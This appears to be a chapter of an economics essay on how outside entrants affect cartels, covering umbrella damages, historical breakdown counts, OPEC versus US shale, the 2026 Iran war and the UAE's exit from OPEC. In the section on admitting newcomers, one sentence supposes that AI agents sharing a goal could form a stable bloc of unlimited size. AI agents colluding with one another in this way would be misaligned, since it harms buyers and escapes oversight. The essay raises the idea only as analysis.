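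Outsiders that raise their prices in this way have done nothing illegal, so a customer who wants to recover the overcharge has to claim it from the cartel. In 2007 the European Commission fined four makers of lifts and escalators, including Kone and Otis, €990 million in total, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-557/12, KONE*. An Austrian railway company, ÖBB-Infrastruktur, had bought from a supplier outside the cartel and sued the cartel's members for what it had overpaid. The Austrian supreme court asked the EU Court of Justice whether European law allowed such a claim. In *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that such buyers must be able to claim compensation if, in the circumstances of the market, the cartel was liable to lead outsiders to raise their prices.

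The ruling has led to few claims. Ghobadian, Lorenzo and Sarmento (2025), in *Umbrella effects in cartel damages litigation*, write that buyers doubt whether they can prove that the cartel caused an outsider's price rise and could have foreseen it. But Canada's Supreme Court upheld the right to sue in 2019, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal accepted umbrella losses in a dairy case after seeing evidence that non-members had raised their prices.

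American courts are divided on umbrella claims, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on them. Caoui counts federal appeals courts in the Fifth and Seventh Circuits among those that accepted such claims, and the Third Circuit among those that refused. The law is unclear enough that Napel and Welter list the same Fifth Circuit decision as a refusal. Courts that refuse often rely on *Illinois Brick*, a Supreme Court decision that bars most buyers further down the supply chain from suing over a cartel's overcharge. The Court reasoned partly that it is hard to trace how a price rise passes from one company to the next, and umbrella claims raise a similar difficulty.

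In a more recent American case, the television company DIRECTV accuses three groups of broadcasters of jointly demanding inflated fees. It lost the channels of two of the groups when it refused to pay. According to DIRECTV's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), a federal appeals court let DIRECTV sue because it was the only target and had a long history of deals with the broadcasters. In August 2026 the broadcasters were asking the Supreme Court to reverse that decision. An umbrella buyer could not easily rely on the decision, because a cartel that sells to a whole market has many more direct victims.

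It seems obvious that making cartels pay for more of the harm they cause would deter them. Napel and Welter show that it can instead lead them to grow. In their model, a cartel that has to compensate the outsiders' customers faces an extra expected cost in each period of

α × β × (P − *c*) × (outsiders' sales),

where α is the chance of getting caught, β is the multiple of the overcharge that courts award, and P − *c* is the margin. In the running market, with β equal to one, the compensation due if the bloc is caught goes up from 1,250 to 1,625. A cartel of fixed size would respond by charging less, and might find it harder to hold together.

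A cartel that includes every supplier has no outsiders, so its costs don't change. But leaving it becomes less attractive. The smaller cartel that remained would now have to pay for the outsiders' sales, so it would charge less, and the firm that left would have to compete against that lower price. Small cartels may therefore collapse while large ones become more stable, and in some markets a larger cartel with higher prices replaces a smaller one.

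This can happen only if cartels with outsiders were stable before the new liability, the liability doesn't end collusion altogether, and larger cartels charge more. Napel and Welter find that the harmful outcome occurs across a fair range of market conditions in their model, but they don't estimate how many real markets meet those conditions.

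## How often has entry broken up cartels?

Outsiders that profit from a cartel's high price can still destroy the cartel by growing until it has too few customers left. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compiles the evidence on how often this has happened. It excludes state-run cartels such as OPEC, whose aims go beyond profit.

Part of their evidence comes from case studies of 50 periods of collusion in 19 industries, from Swedish beer to South African diamonds. Entry was the most common cause of breakdown, ending just over a third of these periods. Failed bargaining, often over how to divide the market, ended about a quarter, the world wars 15%, and legal action slightly more than 10%. Cheating, which many economists since Stigler have treated as the main threat to cartels, ended only three of the 50.

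Some of the entrants were the cartels' own customers. Pharmaceutical companies that bought bromine from a cartel tried to make it themselves, and customers of the potash cartel tried to produce their own potash.

### Why the counts disagree

Other researchers have sorted large numbers of cartels by a few common criteria, and they attribute a smaller role to entry. Levenstein and Suslow report three such studies. Paul Eckbo looked at international cartels between 1819 and 1964. He used two samples because he had detailed information on only some of the cartels. James Griffin covered the years 1888 to 1984, and Suslow covered the period between the world wars.

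| Sample | Cartels | Entry and substitutes | Cheating and disagreement | Wars and other shocks | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 26.1% | 43.5% | 30.4% | – |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 41.4% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | counted under shocks |
| Suslow | 71 | 15.5% | 23.9% | 42.3% | 18.3% |

Griffin's figures add up to more than 100% because he gave some cartels several causes of death.

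Most of the difference between 15.5% and 41.4% comes from events that had little to do with the market. The Second World War and other shocks ended 30 of Suslow's 71 cartels, and prosecutors ended another 13. Entry and substitutes ended 11 of the remaining 28, or 39%. The same calculation gives 38% for Eckbo's first sample. His second sample lists no shocks, so its figure stays at 41%. The figure in the case studies is about half. So when a cartel broke down for economic reasons, outsiders were responsible about two times in five, or somewhat more often. The agreement between the samples is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover many of the same years and probably some of the same cartels.

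The comparison also depends on how causes are grouped. Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow put secret cheating and open quarrels over quotas in one category, which is as large as entry in Griffin's sample and larger in the other three. The case studies count the two separately. Combined, they would come to about 31%, slightly less than entry.

"Entry and substitutes" also includes buyers who switched to a different product. Without them, Griffin's figure drops from 33% to 26%, and in Eckbo's first sample entry alone broke up only three cartels. In the case studies, however, some of the damage done by entrants is classified under another cause. When a cartel invited a newcomer to join and they couldn't agree on its quota, Levenstein and Suslow counted the breakdown as a bargaining problem.

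These counts all miss slow decline, in which a cartel keeps meeting while outsiders take over its market. The leading diamond company had nearly the whole market in 1880 and still had 80% in 1994. In American sugar, the largest firm's share fell from 92% in 1892 to 25% in 1927.

### When the authorities get there first

The same two economists later studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990 (Levenstein and Suslow, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, 2010). A growing fringe of outsiders ended only seven of them, and cheating ended six. Antitrust investigations ended 49, and another 17 collapsed because a member confessed in return for amnesty. The cause is unknown for the other two. The seven that fell to outsiders had lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 8.1 years for the whole sample.

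Seven out of 81 may understate the effect of entry, because a confession often has an economic cause. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company, belonged to cartels in methionine, an amino acid, and in methylglucamine, another chemical. Facing charges over a third cartel, in vitamins, it told the authorities about the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on the price because Monsanto had refused to join and was growing. It kept quiet about the methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

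Citric acid is a similar case. Havell (2015), in *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels*, reports that four large producers set up a cartel in Basel in March 1991. By 1995 its leaders thought it was slowly ending, because one member kept cheating and outsiders, mostly in China, were taking the cartel's customers. Then American authorities raided a member's offices while investigating another cartel, and discovered this one. Levenstein and Suslow correctly list citric acid among the cases that a whistleblower set in motion, but they leave out the customers the cartel had been losing to Chinese producers.

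In 36% of the 81 cartels, members acted against outsiders, for example by buying them or refusing them technology. Levenstein and Suslow write that these cartels were somewhat less likely to break up, but their own estimates put the risk of a breakdown without outside intervention at roughly two to three times as high as for the other cartels. Most of these estimates are not statistically significant. One plausible reason for the higher risk is that cartels mainly fight outsiders who are already a serious threat.

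### The cartels that nobody studies

Researchers can only count cartels that someone discovered. A cartel that newcomers break up within a few months may never be investigated, and Levenstein and Suslow accept that their sample probably has too few short-lived cartels for this reason. The larger sample in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) has the same problem, because it consists of 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. It also doesn't record why the cartels broke up.

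Historians choose cartels differently, partly because they need documents. Successful cartels leave more documents and make better subjects, which may be why the average cartel in the case studies lasted 14 years, compared with averages of about four to ten years in the larger samples. Historians also like industries where cartels repeatedly collapsed and re-formed, so the case studies may contain an unusual number of dramatic breakdowns.

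Entry may have its greatest effect in markets where it prevents cartels from forming, which leaves no cartel to study. Firms have little reason to collude if they expect a price rise to bring in newcomers. Collusion should therefore be more common where entry is costly.

George Symeonidis studied about 150 British industries from the 1950s, when cartels were legal and had to register. He found that collusion was more common in industries that needed more capital, and he took this need for capital as a sign that an industry was harder to enter. Andrew Dick compared 125 American export industries that had formed legal cartels with 125 that had not, and found that cartels tended to form where entry was slow.

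The evidence is mixed. Peter Asch and Joseph Seneca compared 51 companies convicted of collusion with 50 others and found that the convicted ones were less likely to come from industries with high barriers to entry. However, nobody knows whether the other 50 were innocent or had not been caught. If a few firms protected by high barriers can keep prices high without ever meeting, they will rarely be convicted. Symeonidis's study largely avoids this problem because the firms in it colluded legally and had less to hide, so I would give it more weight.

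### Cartels whose members come and go

Havell's thesis seems to contradict the idea that entry endangers cartels. He examined 91 cartels that the European Commission fined between 2001 and 2011, and recorded when each firm joined and left. A cartel whose membership never changed was 82% more likely to break down at any given time than one that firms had joined late or left early.

This comparison favors the changing cartels, because a cartel that survives for 20 years has had more time to gain and lose members. To reduce this bias, Havell calculated the share of a cartel's life that its average member had spent inside it. By this measure, a cartel whose members all stayed from beginning to end was only about 25% more likely to break down than one with an average score. He acknowledges that some bias may remain.

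The firms that left early were mostly small. Havell estimates that a firm making 1% of a cartel's output had a 27% chance of leaving early, compared with 6% for a firm making half of it. Losing a small producer does little harm to the other members, so a strong cartel can tolerate it.

But "entry" in Havell's data means joining the cartel, and a firm that joins may already have been in the market for decades. A newcomer that joins also stops competing with the cartel, and the Commission's decisions contain little information about suppliers that never joined. So although his result is good evidence that a member's departure does not signal collapse, it is weak evidence about what happens when independent suppliers expand.

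### Salt, rubber and vitamins

How much damage outsiders do depends on how fast they can grow. They responded fastest to American salt producers, who formed the first known price-fixing cartel in the United States. During the nineteenth century the producers repeatedly agreed to set prices, limit output or give each other exclusive territories, sometimes with help from state governments. Every agreement collapsed within two years. Levenstein, who studied them, concluded that barriers to entry were too low. Better organisation could not solve that, because any agreement that raised the price also made it worthwhile for more people to produce salt. Karen Clay and Werner Troesken found much the same in American whiskey distilling at the end of the century.

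Rubber shows how much a cartel can charge when outsiders need years to expand. Between 1922 and 1928, Britain restricted rubber exports from its colonies in Asia, while growers in the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, could sell as much as they wanted. Griffin estimates that the price reached five times marginal cost, a markup of 400%. This was the largest markup of any cartel in his sample, where the average was 45%.

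If 50 was the most profitable price, the formula for a bloc's best margin gives an elasticity of residual demand of only 1.25, so the outsiders' response must have been weak. This is a rough guide, because the British government may have had aims other than profit. Rubber trees have to grow for several years before anyone can tap them, so at first Dutch growers could respond only with trees they had already planted.

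Britain had no authority over those growers, and every cut in its own exports made their rubber more valuable. It could keep the price up and let them expand, or abandon the restriction. But outsiders may not have been the only reason the scheme ended. Griffin names technological change as the decisive cause of a rubber cartel's collapse, though he may have meant another one in the 1930s.

Entry by an independent AI model could resemble entry into either the salt or the rubber market. Developing a new model takes time, as growing a rubber tree does, but once it exists, its owner can expand supply as fast as they can get computers to run more copies.

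The vitamin cartels of the 1990s faced outsiders who expanded almost as quickly as the salt makers did. Levenstein and Suslow attribute the end of the cartels in vitamins B1, B2 and B6 mainly to exports from China, although cheating also weakened the B2 cartel. Chinese producers' share of the world B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. Chinese companies also challenged the vitamin C cartel in the same decade.

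If total sales stayed about the same, everyone else's sales fell by almost half in two years. The members could keep their price and go on losing customers, or match the Chinese price and give up the margin the cartel existed to protect. According to Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss member, the members recognised by the first half of 1994 that the agreement was no longer viable, and ended it.

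## What did US shale oil do to OPEC's power over prices?

The counts in the last section leave out state-run cartels such as OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. Iraq, Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded it in 1960, and its members agree on how much oil each will produce. Around 2010, American companies began extracting large amounts of oil from shale. They grew much faster than most earlier outsiders, and OPEC has changed its strategy towards them more than once.

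### Why shale was an unusual outsider

Conventional oil flows fairly easily through rock to a vertical well. Shale holds its oil so tightly that drillers have to drill sideways through the rock for a mile or more and crack it with water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, which is called fracking. Shale's share of world oil production rose from less than 1% in 2005 to 10% in 2018, according to *The Shale Revolution and the Dynamics of the Oil Market* (Balke, Jin and Yücel, 2020).

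Shale producers differ from earlier outsiders mainly in speed. *A World Equilibrium Model of the Oil Market* (Bornstein, Krusell and Rebelo, 2017) used data on about 14,000 oil fields and found that a conventional field starts producing 12 years after the first investment, on average, while a fracking field takes one year. Extracting oil 1% faster also raises operating costs by only about 2% at a fracking field, compared with about 6% at a conventional field.

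Shale producers can also cut production quickly. A shale well's output falls by nearly 70% in its first year, so a company that stops drilling will soon have much less oil to sell. Between January 2009 and September 2014, the number of oil rigs operating in the United States rose from 345 to 1,600 as the oil price rose from $42 to $93 a barrel. By February 2016, the price had fallen to $30 and the number of rigs to 400.

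Many separate companies drill for US shale oil, and none can move the world price alone. They fit the textbook model of a competitive fringe about as well as any large industry does.

### From high prices to a price war

Oil cost about $105 a barrel in 2012 and again in the spring of 2014, which made shale very profitable. According to *OPEC vs US shale* (Behar and Ritz, 2016), the average shale producer needed about $75 to break even in 2014, while Saudi officials put their own costs below $10. Shale output almost doubled in two years, from 2.25 to 4.25 million barrels a day, and this increase nearly matched the growth in world demand.

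The price of oil began to fall in mid-2014. OPEC's members had cut production together after the 2008 financial crisis, but in November 2014 they decided not to. Ali al-Naimi, the Saudi oil minister, argued that a cut would only hand market share to others. OPEC produced 1.25 million barrels a day more in 2015 than in 2014, and the price averaged $50 a barrel. Al-Naimi denied having declared war on shale, though in February 2016 he told high-cost producers to "lower their costs, borrow cash or liquidate".

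### When it pays to squeeze

Behar and Ritz asked whether this could have been OPEC's most profitable choice. In their model, OPEC can either accommodate shale producers by setting the best price for itself while they sell all they can, or squeeze them by lowering the price to their cost, at which point they stop producing.

A simplified version keeps the running example's demand of 100 − P and gives OPEC the bloc's cost of 10. The difference is that shale producers can make every unit for 20, up to a fixed capacity, K, which they use in full whenever the price is above 20. If OPEC accommodates them, its residual demand is 100 − K − P and its profit is

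(100 − K − P) × (P − 10).

OPEC's best price is (110 − K)/2. At that price it sells (90 − K)/2 units and earns (90 − K)/2 on each, so its profit is ((90 − K)/2)². If it squeezes instead, it charges 20, sells 80 units and earns 800, whatever the value of K.

| Shale capacity (K) | Price if OPEC accommodates | OPEC's profit from accommodating | OPEC's profit from squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 2,025 | – |
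| 10 | 50 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 20 | 45 | 1,225 | 800 |
| 30 | 40 | 900 | 800 |
| 33.4 | 38.3 | 800 | 800 |
| 40 | 35 | 625 | 800 |

OPEC should therefore switch when shale capacity passes about 33. The price then drops at once from 38 to 20, and OPEC's output jumps from 28 units to 80. A little extra shale can cause a crash if OPEC has enough idle capacity to flood the market.

This sudden switch happens because all shale producers leave the market at the same price. In the earlier version of the market, where outsiders' costs rose gradually, the bloc did better by leaving them a small share than by driving them all out.

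Behar and Ritz argue that OPEC's decision should be judged against what it would earn by accommodating shale, not against its past revenue, which critics used to fault the decision. With a shale capacity of 40, if OPEC squeezes shale producers it earns less than half of what it earned before shale arrived, but it would earn even less by accommodating them. The squeeze is worthwhile even if OPEC never raises the price again, whereas the incumbent in classic theories of limit pricing has to raise it later.

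The threshold also depends on conditions other than shale's size. If demand is *a* − P, OPEC's cost is *c*, shale's cost is *s* and other outsiders produce L units whatever happens, OPEC should squeeze when K exceeds

*a* − *c* − L − (1 + λ) × √[(*a* − *s* − L) × (*s* − *c*) / λ].

Here λ measures how well OPEC can restrict its members' output, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect cartel. In the simplified case, the threshold falls from 33 to 27 if buyers want 10 units less at every price, and to 25 if λ is one-third. A weaker cartel gains less from accommodating, so it has less to lose from a squeeze.

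Lower shale costs have the opposite effect. If shale's cost fell from 20 to 15, the threshold would rise to 49, because OPEC would have to give up half its remaining margin to drive shale producers out. An outsider can therefore protect itself by becoming more efficient, even if it doesn't grow.

### Does the model fit what happened?

For their calibration, Behar and Ritz set OPEC's cost at $10 a barrel and shale's at $90 in 2012 and $85 in 2014. They assumed that a 1% price rise reduces demand by about 0.14%, and chose λ to match actual prices and output, which gave a value of roughly one-third.

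In 2012 the threshold was 3.8 million barrels a day, and shale producers had a capacity of 2.0 million. In the second quarter of 2014 the threshold was 5.5 million and capacity was 4.0 million. So OPEC was right to accommodate shale in both years, but by 2014 a squeeze would have been more profitable if demand had been about 3% lower, or if shale had cost $92 a barrel instead of $85. Both are fairly small changes. A squeeze would also have been more profitable if shale capacity had reached 5.5 million, which US government forecasters expected within a decade.

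The model fits the later fall in prices less well. It predicts that when OPEC squeezes, the price falls to shale's production cost, which would have meant about $85, but oil averaged $50 in 2015. To get a price of $55, Behar and Ritz had to assume that shale cost only $55 to produce, and a lower shale cost makes the squeeze more costly for OPEC. With a shale capacity of 5.5 million, the squeeze is then profitable only if λ is no higher than 0.21. They had no separate evidence for that value and chose it because it made the squeeze just profitable.

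Their calibration is good evidence that a squeeze could have been rational, but they don't claim that it was the most likely explanation. OPEC may instead have failed to agree on a cut, which would look much the same from the outside. Iraq was exempt from the quotas, and al-Naimi reportedly arrived at the last minute for the mid-2014 meeting, left after a few hours and proposed meeting only once a year.

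Shale survived, and by late 2016 its output was only 16% below its early 2015 peak. Companies concentrated on their best wells and improved their methods, and the average price they needed to break even fell by almost half in two years, to about $40. Some had also locked in higher prices for their oil in advance. If shale's cost in the 2015 scenario is $40 instead of $55, the formula gives a threshold of about 12 million barrels a day, more than twice shale's capacity. OPEC should then have gone back to accommodating shale, and in November 2016 it agreed to a modest cut.

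### The alliance with Russia

In 2016 OPEC formed a wider alliance, OPEC+, with several producers outside the cartel, the largest of which is Russia. In *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributes the alliance's creation largely to the fall in prices that growing US shale output had caused.

The alliance matters because a larger share of the market makes restraint more profitable. OPEC produced 35% of the world's crude oil in 2025, and OPEC+ produced 46%. If, for illustration, the long-run elasticity is 0.5 for demand and 1 for outside supply, the formula for a bloc's best margin gives 30% of the price for a bloc the size of OPEC and 44% for one the size of OPEC+. Actual margins depend on whether members keep to their quotas, and a larger group has more members that might exceed them.

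From April 2023, several OPEC+ countries made further voluntary cuts to support the price, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) making some of the largest. In 2025 the group began to raise output again. OPEC's production of crude and other liquids, excluding the UAE, rose from 28.4 to 29.3 million barrels a day, and the average price of Brent, the international benchmark, fell from $81 to $69 a barrel. This time US crude output rose despite the lower price, from 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024 to 13.7 million in 2025.

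### How much shale has lowered the price

Oil prices have swung so much since 2010 that the effect of shale is hard to see in them. Economists therefore model the market and compare the price with and without shale.

Balke, Jin and Yucel (2024) estimate that shale lowers the oil price by 24% in the short run and by 48% once the industry has finished growing. They treat Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE, which they call core OPEC, as the dominant seller, and put the other OPEC members in the fringe. Core OPEC keeps its market share constant as shale grows. In their 2020 draft, shale took most of its gains from conventional producers elsewhere.

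Bornstein and colleagues treat all of OPEC as one cartel and get a similar result. When fracking companies supply 20% of the world's oil, the long-run price is 46% lower than without them, while OPEC's share only slips from 42.3% to 40.1%. They then ran the model again with OPEC's members competing against one another, and fracking lowered the price by only 17%. The comparison suggests that well over half of the 46% comes from the cartel's loss of power, and the rest from the extra oil. (Bornstein and colleagues put the cartel's part at "more than one-third", which seems too low given their own figures.)

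A cartel can lose this much power and still keep its market share. When outside supply doubled in the running example, the bloc also kept its share, by giving up more than a quarter of its margin.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume that a dominant seller faces a competitive fringe and that shale will eventually supply a fifth of the market. Bornstein and colleagues expect fracking to reduce oil price volatility by more than 40% in the long run, because shale producers can respond quickly. The data so far give this only modest support. Between 2011 and 2019, when shale was still growing, prices were only 5% less volatile than in the previous four decades.

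A European Central Bank study, *Much ado about nothing* (Foroni and Stracca, 2019), seems to contradict both. Foroni and Stracca estimated how much more oil the world produces when the price rises. They couldn't simply compare prices with output, because a war that cuts production also raises the price. Instead, they estimated changes in demand from monthly data, then measured how production responded to the price movements those changes caused. A 10% price rise increased world output by only 0.2% to 0.4% in the short run, and they found no clear change in this response after 2010.

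However, Foroni and Stracca measured the slope of the supply curve, while the other two studies estimate how far shale has moved the price. In the simplified case above, shale producers with a capacity of 20 sell 20 units at any price above their cost, so their supply doesn't respond to the price in that range. They still lower OPEC's best price from 55 to 45.

The world supply curve also includes OPEC's own decisions. Foroni and Stracca found signs that American production had become more responsive to prices over several months and Saudi production less so, although neither change was statistically significant. If both changes are real, they partly cancel out in the world total. Outside producers' response is what limits a cartel, and the evidence for that response is stronger. Newell and Prest, cited by Balke and colleagues, found that US oil supply had become 13 times as responsive to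 prices as before shale.

Economists disagree about what caused the 2014 crash. The EIA blames shale, but Lutz Kilian, whom Foroni and Stracca cite, concluded that shale was not the cause. The 2020 draft by Balke and colleagues also found that shale had contributed little to price movements up to about 2014. Behar and Ritz's threshold could reconcile these views, since a modest amount of extra shale might have prompted OPEC to stop restraining its output. This explanation works only if OPEC was choosing between the two strategies.

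### What the Iran war did to prices

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and most tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz soon stopped. Gulf producers that could not ship their oil had to stop pumping it. Middle Eastern producers had shut down 10.9 million barrels a day of output at the peak in May, and 2.5 million was still shut down in October, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for November. Brent averaged $124 a barrel in October. It had fallen to $90.84 by 27 November, according to the Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

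OPEC had little to do with the $91 oil price. In November 2025 the EIA (2025) forecast that Brent would average $55 in 2026, but by October 2026 it expected $96. The difference of about $41 is a rough estimate of the war's effect. The original forecast might have turned out too low even without the war, but it was plausible because the world produced 1.9 million barrels a day more than it consumed in 2025.

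The timing of the price changes also points to the war. Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions* reports that Brent fell to $69 on 2 July, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the conflict. The price rose again when attacks on tankers resumed. OPEC+ quotas mattered much less than usual, because several members could not export as much as they were allowed to produce. Most Gulf producers in 2026 had to hold back oil, whereas a cartel's members do so by choice. Producers with no way around the strait had little oil to sell at the higher prices.

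The war helped shale producers in the way a cartel's price umbrella would, by keeping the oil price above their costs. The main American oil price averaged $84 a barrel from January to August, up from $65 in 2025. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports that companies in the two largest basins of the Permian, the shale region of Texas and New Mexico, needed $63 to $69 to break even.

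US producers still responded slowly to the higher price. US crude output in the first half of 2026 was only 2% (0.3 million barrels a day) higher than a year before. About two-thirds of the increase came from offshore fields in the Gulf of Mexico, mainly from large projects that companies had started long before the war. In its October outlook, the EIA expected US output to average 13.9 million barrels a day in 2026, up from the 13.6 million it had forecast before the war. The expected Brent price had risen by 75% and expected output by 2%, which implies a supply elasticity of about 0.03 within the year.

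One reason is that the first half of the year included only four months of war, and even a shale project takes about a year to start producing. Companies also have to guess how long a high price will last. In Bornstein and colleagues' model, brief disruptions have almost no effect on investment, because new wells would start producing after the price had fallen. The EIA expects Brent to fall to $77 by the end of 2027.

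The same model does less well on sudden changes in OPEC's output. In the model, fracking companies adjust so quickly that such a change moves the price only about a tenth as much as it would without them. Shale had nothing like that effect in 2026, although the war cut output far more than the disruptions in the model do, and shale had not yet reached the size the model assumes. American shale producers seem to limit what OPEC can charge over several years, but they can do little about a shortage that lasts a few months.

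### The UAE leaves

On 28 April 2026, in the middle of the war, the UAE announced that it would leave OPEC on 1 May. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit*, writes that years of growing tension had signalled the decision. The UAE said it wanted to prioritise expanding its production capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post-OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*.

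The UAE was much like the cartel member in the running example that earns more by leaving and using its whole capacity. In 2025 it could produce 4.2 million barrels of crude a day but produced only 3.4 million, leaving about a fifth of its capacity idle. It had accepted some of the largest voluntary cuts while building new capacity.

A member's departure from OPEC would normally lower the oil price, but the war hid any such effect in 2026. The UAE was one of only two Gulf members that could export oil without using the Strait of Hormuz. Its pipeline around the strait carries up to 1.8 million barrels a day, and the country plans to double that capacity by 2027.

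Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude production in 2025 would have been 31% instead of 35%, and OPEC+'s share 42% instead of 46%. With the same illustrative elasticities, the best margin for OPEC+ falls from 44% to 39% of the price. Losing the UAE's idle capacity may matter more, because a bloc needs such capacity to threaten outsiders with a squeeze.

The other members have stayed together so far. Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) described the alliance in August as surprisingly capable of acting, though its members still disagreed about quotas. Seven members, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, have kept their production targets unchanged since September. But quotas are easy to keep when the war prevents some members from exceeding them, and Iraq is already negotiating for a higher one.

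The EIA expects most Middle Eastern production outside Iran to recover by mid-2027, when quotas will matter again. The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, expects the UAE to produce more than 5 million barrels a day that year. That would be about 1.6 million more than its crude output in 2025, or somewhat less if the forecast also counts other liquids. The EIA forecasts an increase of only 0.6 million for the United States over the same two years.

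## Can a bloc take newcomers in or buy them out?

In 2016 OPEC formed an alliance with some of its largest competitors. Many cartels face a similar decision about firms that entered the market only because the cartel had raised the price, which economists call collusion-induced entry. Such a firm may not want to compete hard, since it entered for the profit. The cartel can let it share that profit by offering it a quota or buying it.

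### How many members can share the profit

Suppose a cartel earns 100 a year, its *N* members share this equally, and they value profit a year from now at 0.9 times the same profit today. The stream of profit is then worth 100 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 1,000, and each member's share is worth 1,000/*N*.

If entering the market costs 200 and every newcomer gets a seat, firms keep arriving until the cartel has five members, because a sixth seat would be worth only 167. If the cartel began with two members, the value of each founder's seat falls from 500 to 200, so together they lose 600. The three newcomers only break even, because they spent 600 on entering and their seats are worth 600 in total. Buyers pay the same price as before, even though the market has more than twice as many suppliers. The only effect of entry is that much of the cartel's gain has gone into extra factories.

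The founders would do better if they could hold newcomers to small quotas. A place in the cartel with 10% of the profit is worth 100, so no firm would pay 200 to get it. But a firm that has already built its factory can threaten to undercut the cartel unless it gets a larger share.

The temptation to cheat also limits the number of members. A member that cheats can take the whole 100 once, so it stays loyal only if its seat is worth at least 100, or 10% of the total. The cartel can have no more than ten members, however it divides the money. Lowering the price would not raise this limit, because it would reduce the gain from cheating and the reward for loyalty in the same proportion.

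If entry costs only 50, the cartel grows to ten members, and each seat is worth 100, twice the entry cost. An eleventh seat would be worth 91 if the cartel held, but with eleven equal members each would gain by cheating. The price would then fall to cost, and the newcomer would lose its 50. A profit-seeking firm that foresees this stays out. The low entry cost therefore protects the cartel, because it brings membership to the point where one more firm would end the collusion.

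That protection depends on what the newcomer expects and how fast the cartel reacts. An entrant that surprised the cartel could undercut it for a year and earn up to 100, which more than covers its costs. An entrant that was too optimistic would lose money but still end the collusion.

A rival set up by buyers does not need to make a profit. In the running example, where demand is a straight line, a cartel without outsiders costs buyers one and a half times what it earns, so buyers here lose 150 a year, which is worth 1,500 over time. Any buyer that makes more than a thirtieth of all purchases would gain by spending 50 to end the cartel, although it would prefer another buyer to pay. If the new rival can supply the whole market at cost and has no interest in a quota, it can break a cartel of two as easily as a cartel of ten.

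The limit of ten exists only because each member has an incentive to cheat. If AI agents all had the same goal, their bloc could admit any number of newcomers who shared it without becoming less stable.

Some models suggest that the prospect of entry affects a cartel before anyone has entered. *Sustaining collusion in markets with entry driven by balanced growth*, by Correia da Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos, studies a growing market that attracts a new firm. If the firms choose quantities and punish cheating by returning to ordinary competition, a member can gain by breaking up the cartel early, because this deters the newcomer. Collusion is then harder to sustain before entry than after it, even though entry adds a firm. The result reverses if firms choose prices or punish cheating more effectively.

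Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* describes a case in which the possibility of entry may help a cartel. In his model, a price war can bankrupt firms. If nobody can enter and certain other conditions hold, patient firms fight until at most one is left. Possible entry makes winning such a war less attractive, presumably because the survivor would soon face new competitors, so the firms may prefer to collude.

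### Which outsiders are worth including

A firm's size affects both whether a cartel gains from admitting it and whether it wants to join. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) models an industry whose firms have the same unit cost but different capacities. Cartel members divide their sales in proportion to capacity, while outsiders slightly undercut them and sell all they can make.

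Bos and Harrington prove that existing members always earn more when an outsider joins, because the cartel then controls more capacity and can raise the price. Their outsiders are already producing, whereas the newcomers in the example above, who each reduced the value of everyone's seat, had not yet built anything. Incumbents would prefer that a new firm never appeared, but once it has a factory, they would rather have it inside the cartel, and anyone thinking of building a factory can foresee this.

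In their model a larger cartel is also easier to hold together. Members keep to a price P as long as

D(P) ≥ K − δ × K_C,

where D(P) is the quantity buyers want, K is the capacity of the whole industry, K_C is the cartel's capacity, and δ again measures how much members value future profit. When an outsider joins, K_C rises and the condition becomes easier to meet. The reason is that a cheat can sell only what its own factory can make. In the ten-member example, a cheat could supply the whole market.

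An outsider may still refuse to join. Suppose demand is 100 − P and the industry can make up to 130 units at a cost of 10 each. Two firms, with capacities of 40 and 25, form a cartel. The outsiders are another firm with a capacity of 25 and four small firms with a capacity of 10 each. The cartel's best price is 22.5, at which it sells 12.5 units and earns a profit of 156.

| Outsider's capacity | Its profit outside | Its profit as a member | Rise in the cartel's profit if it buys the outsider |
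|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 41 | 150 |
| 25 | 312.5 | 174 | 469 |

Joining would cost the small firm two-thirds of its profit and the larger one 44%. Bos and Harrington prove that this pattern holds generally. A large firm raises the price more by joining and gives up a smaller percentage of its sales. A very small firm would have to leave part of its factory idle while the price hardly changed.

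Neither of the outsiders in the table would accept a quota, but the cartel could buy either of them at a price that suits both sides. The small firm is worth 150 a year to the cartel and earns 125 on its own, a difference of 25. For the larger firm, the difference is 156. In this market, this difference always equals a quarter of the square of the outsider's capacity, so buying a very small firm is hardly worth the trouble.

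Each purchase also makes the next one more expensive. When the cartel buys one small firm, the cartel's most profitable price rises from 22.5 to 27.5, and the remaining small firms each earn 175 instead of 125. A small firm that expects the cartel to buy others should therefore hold out.

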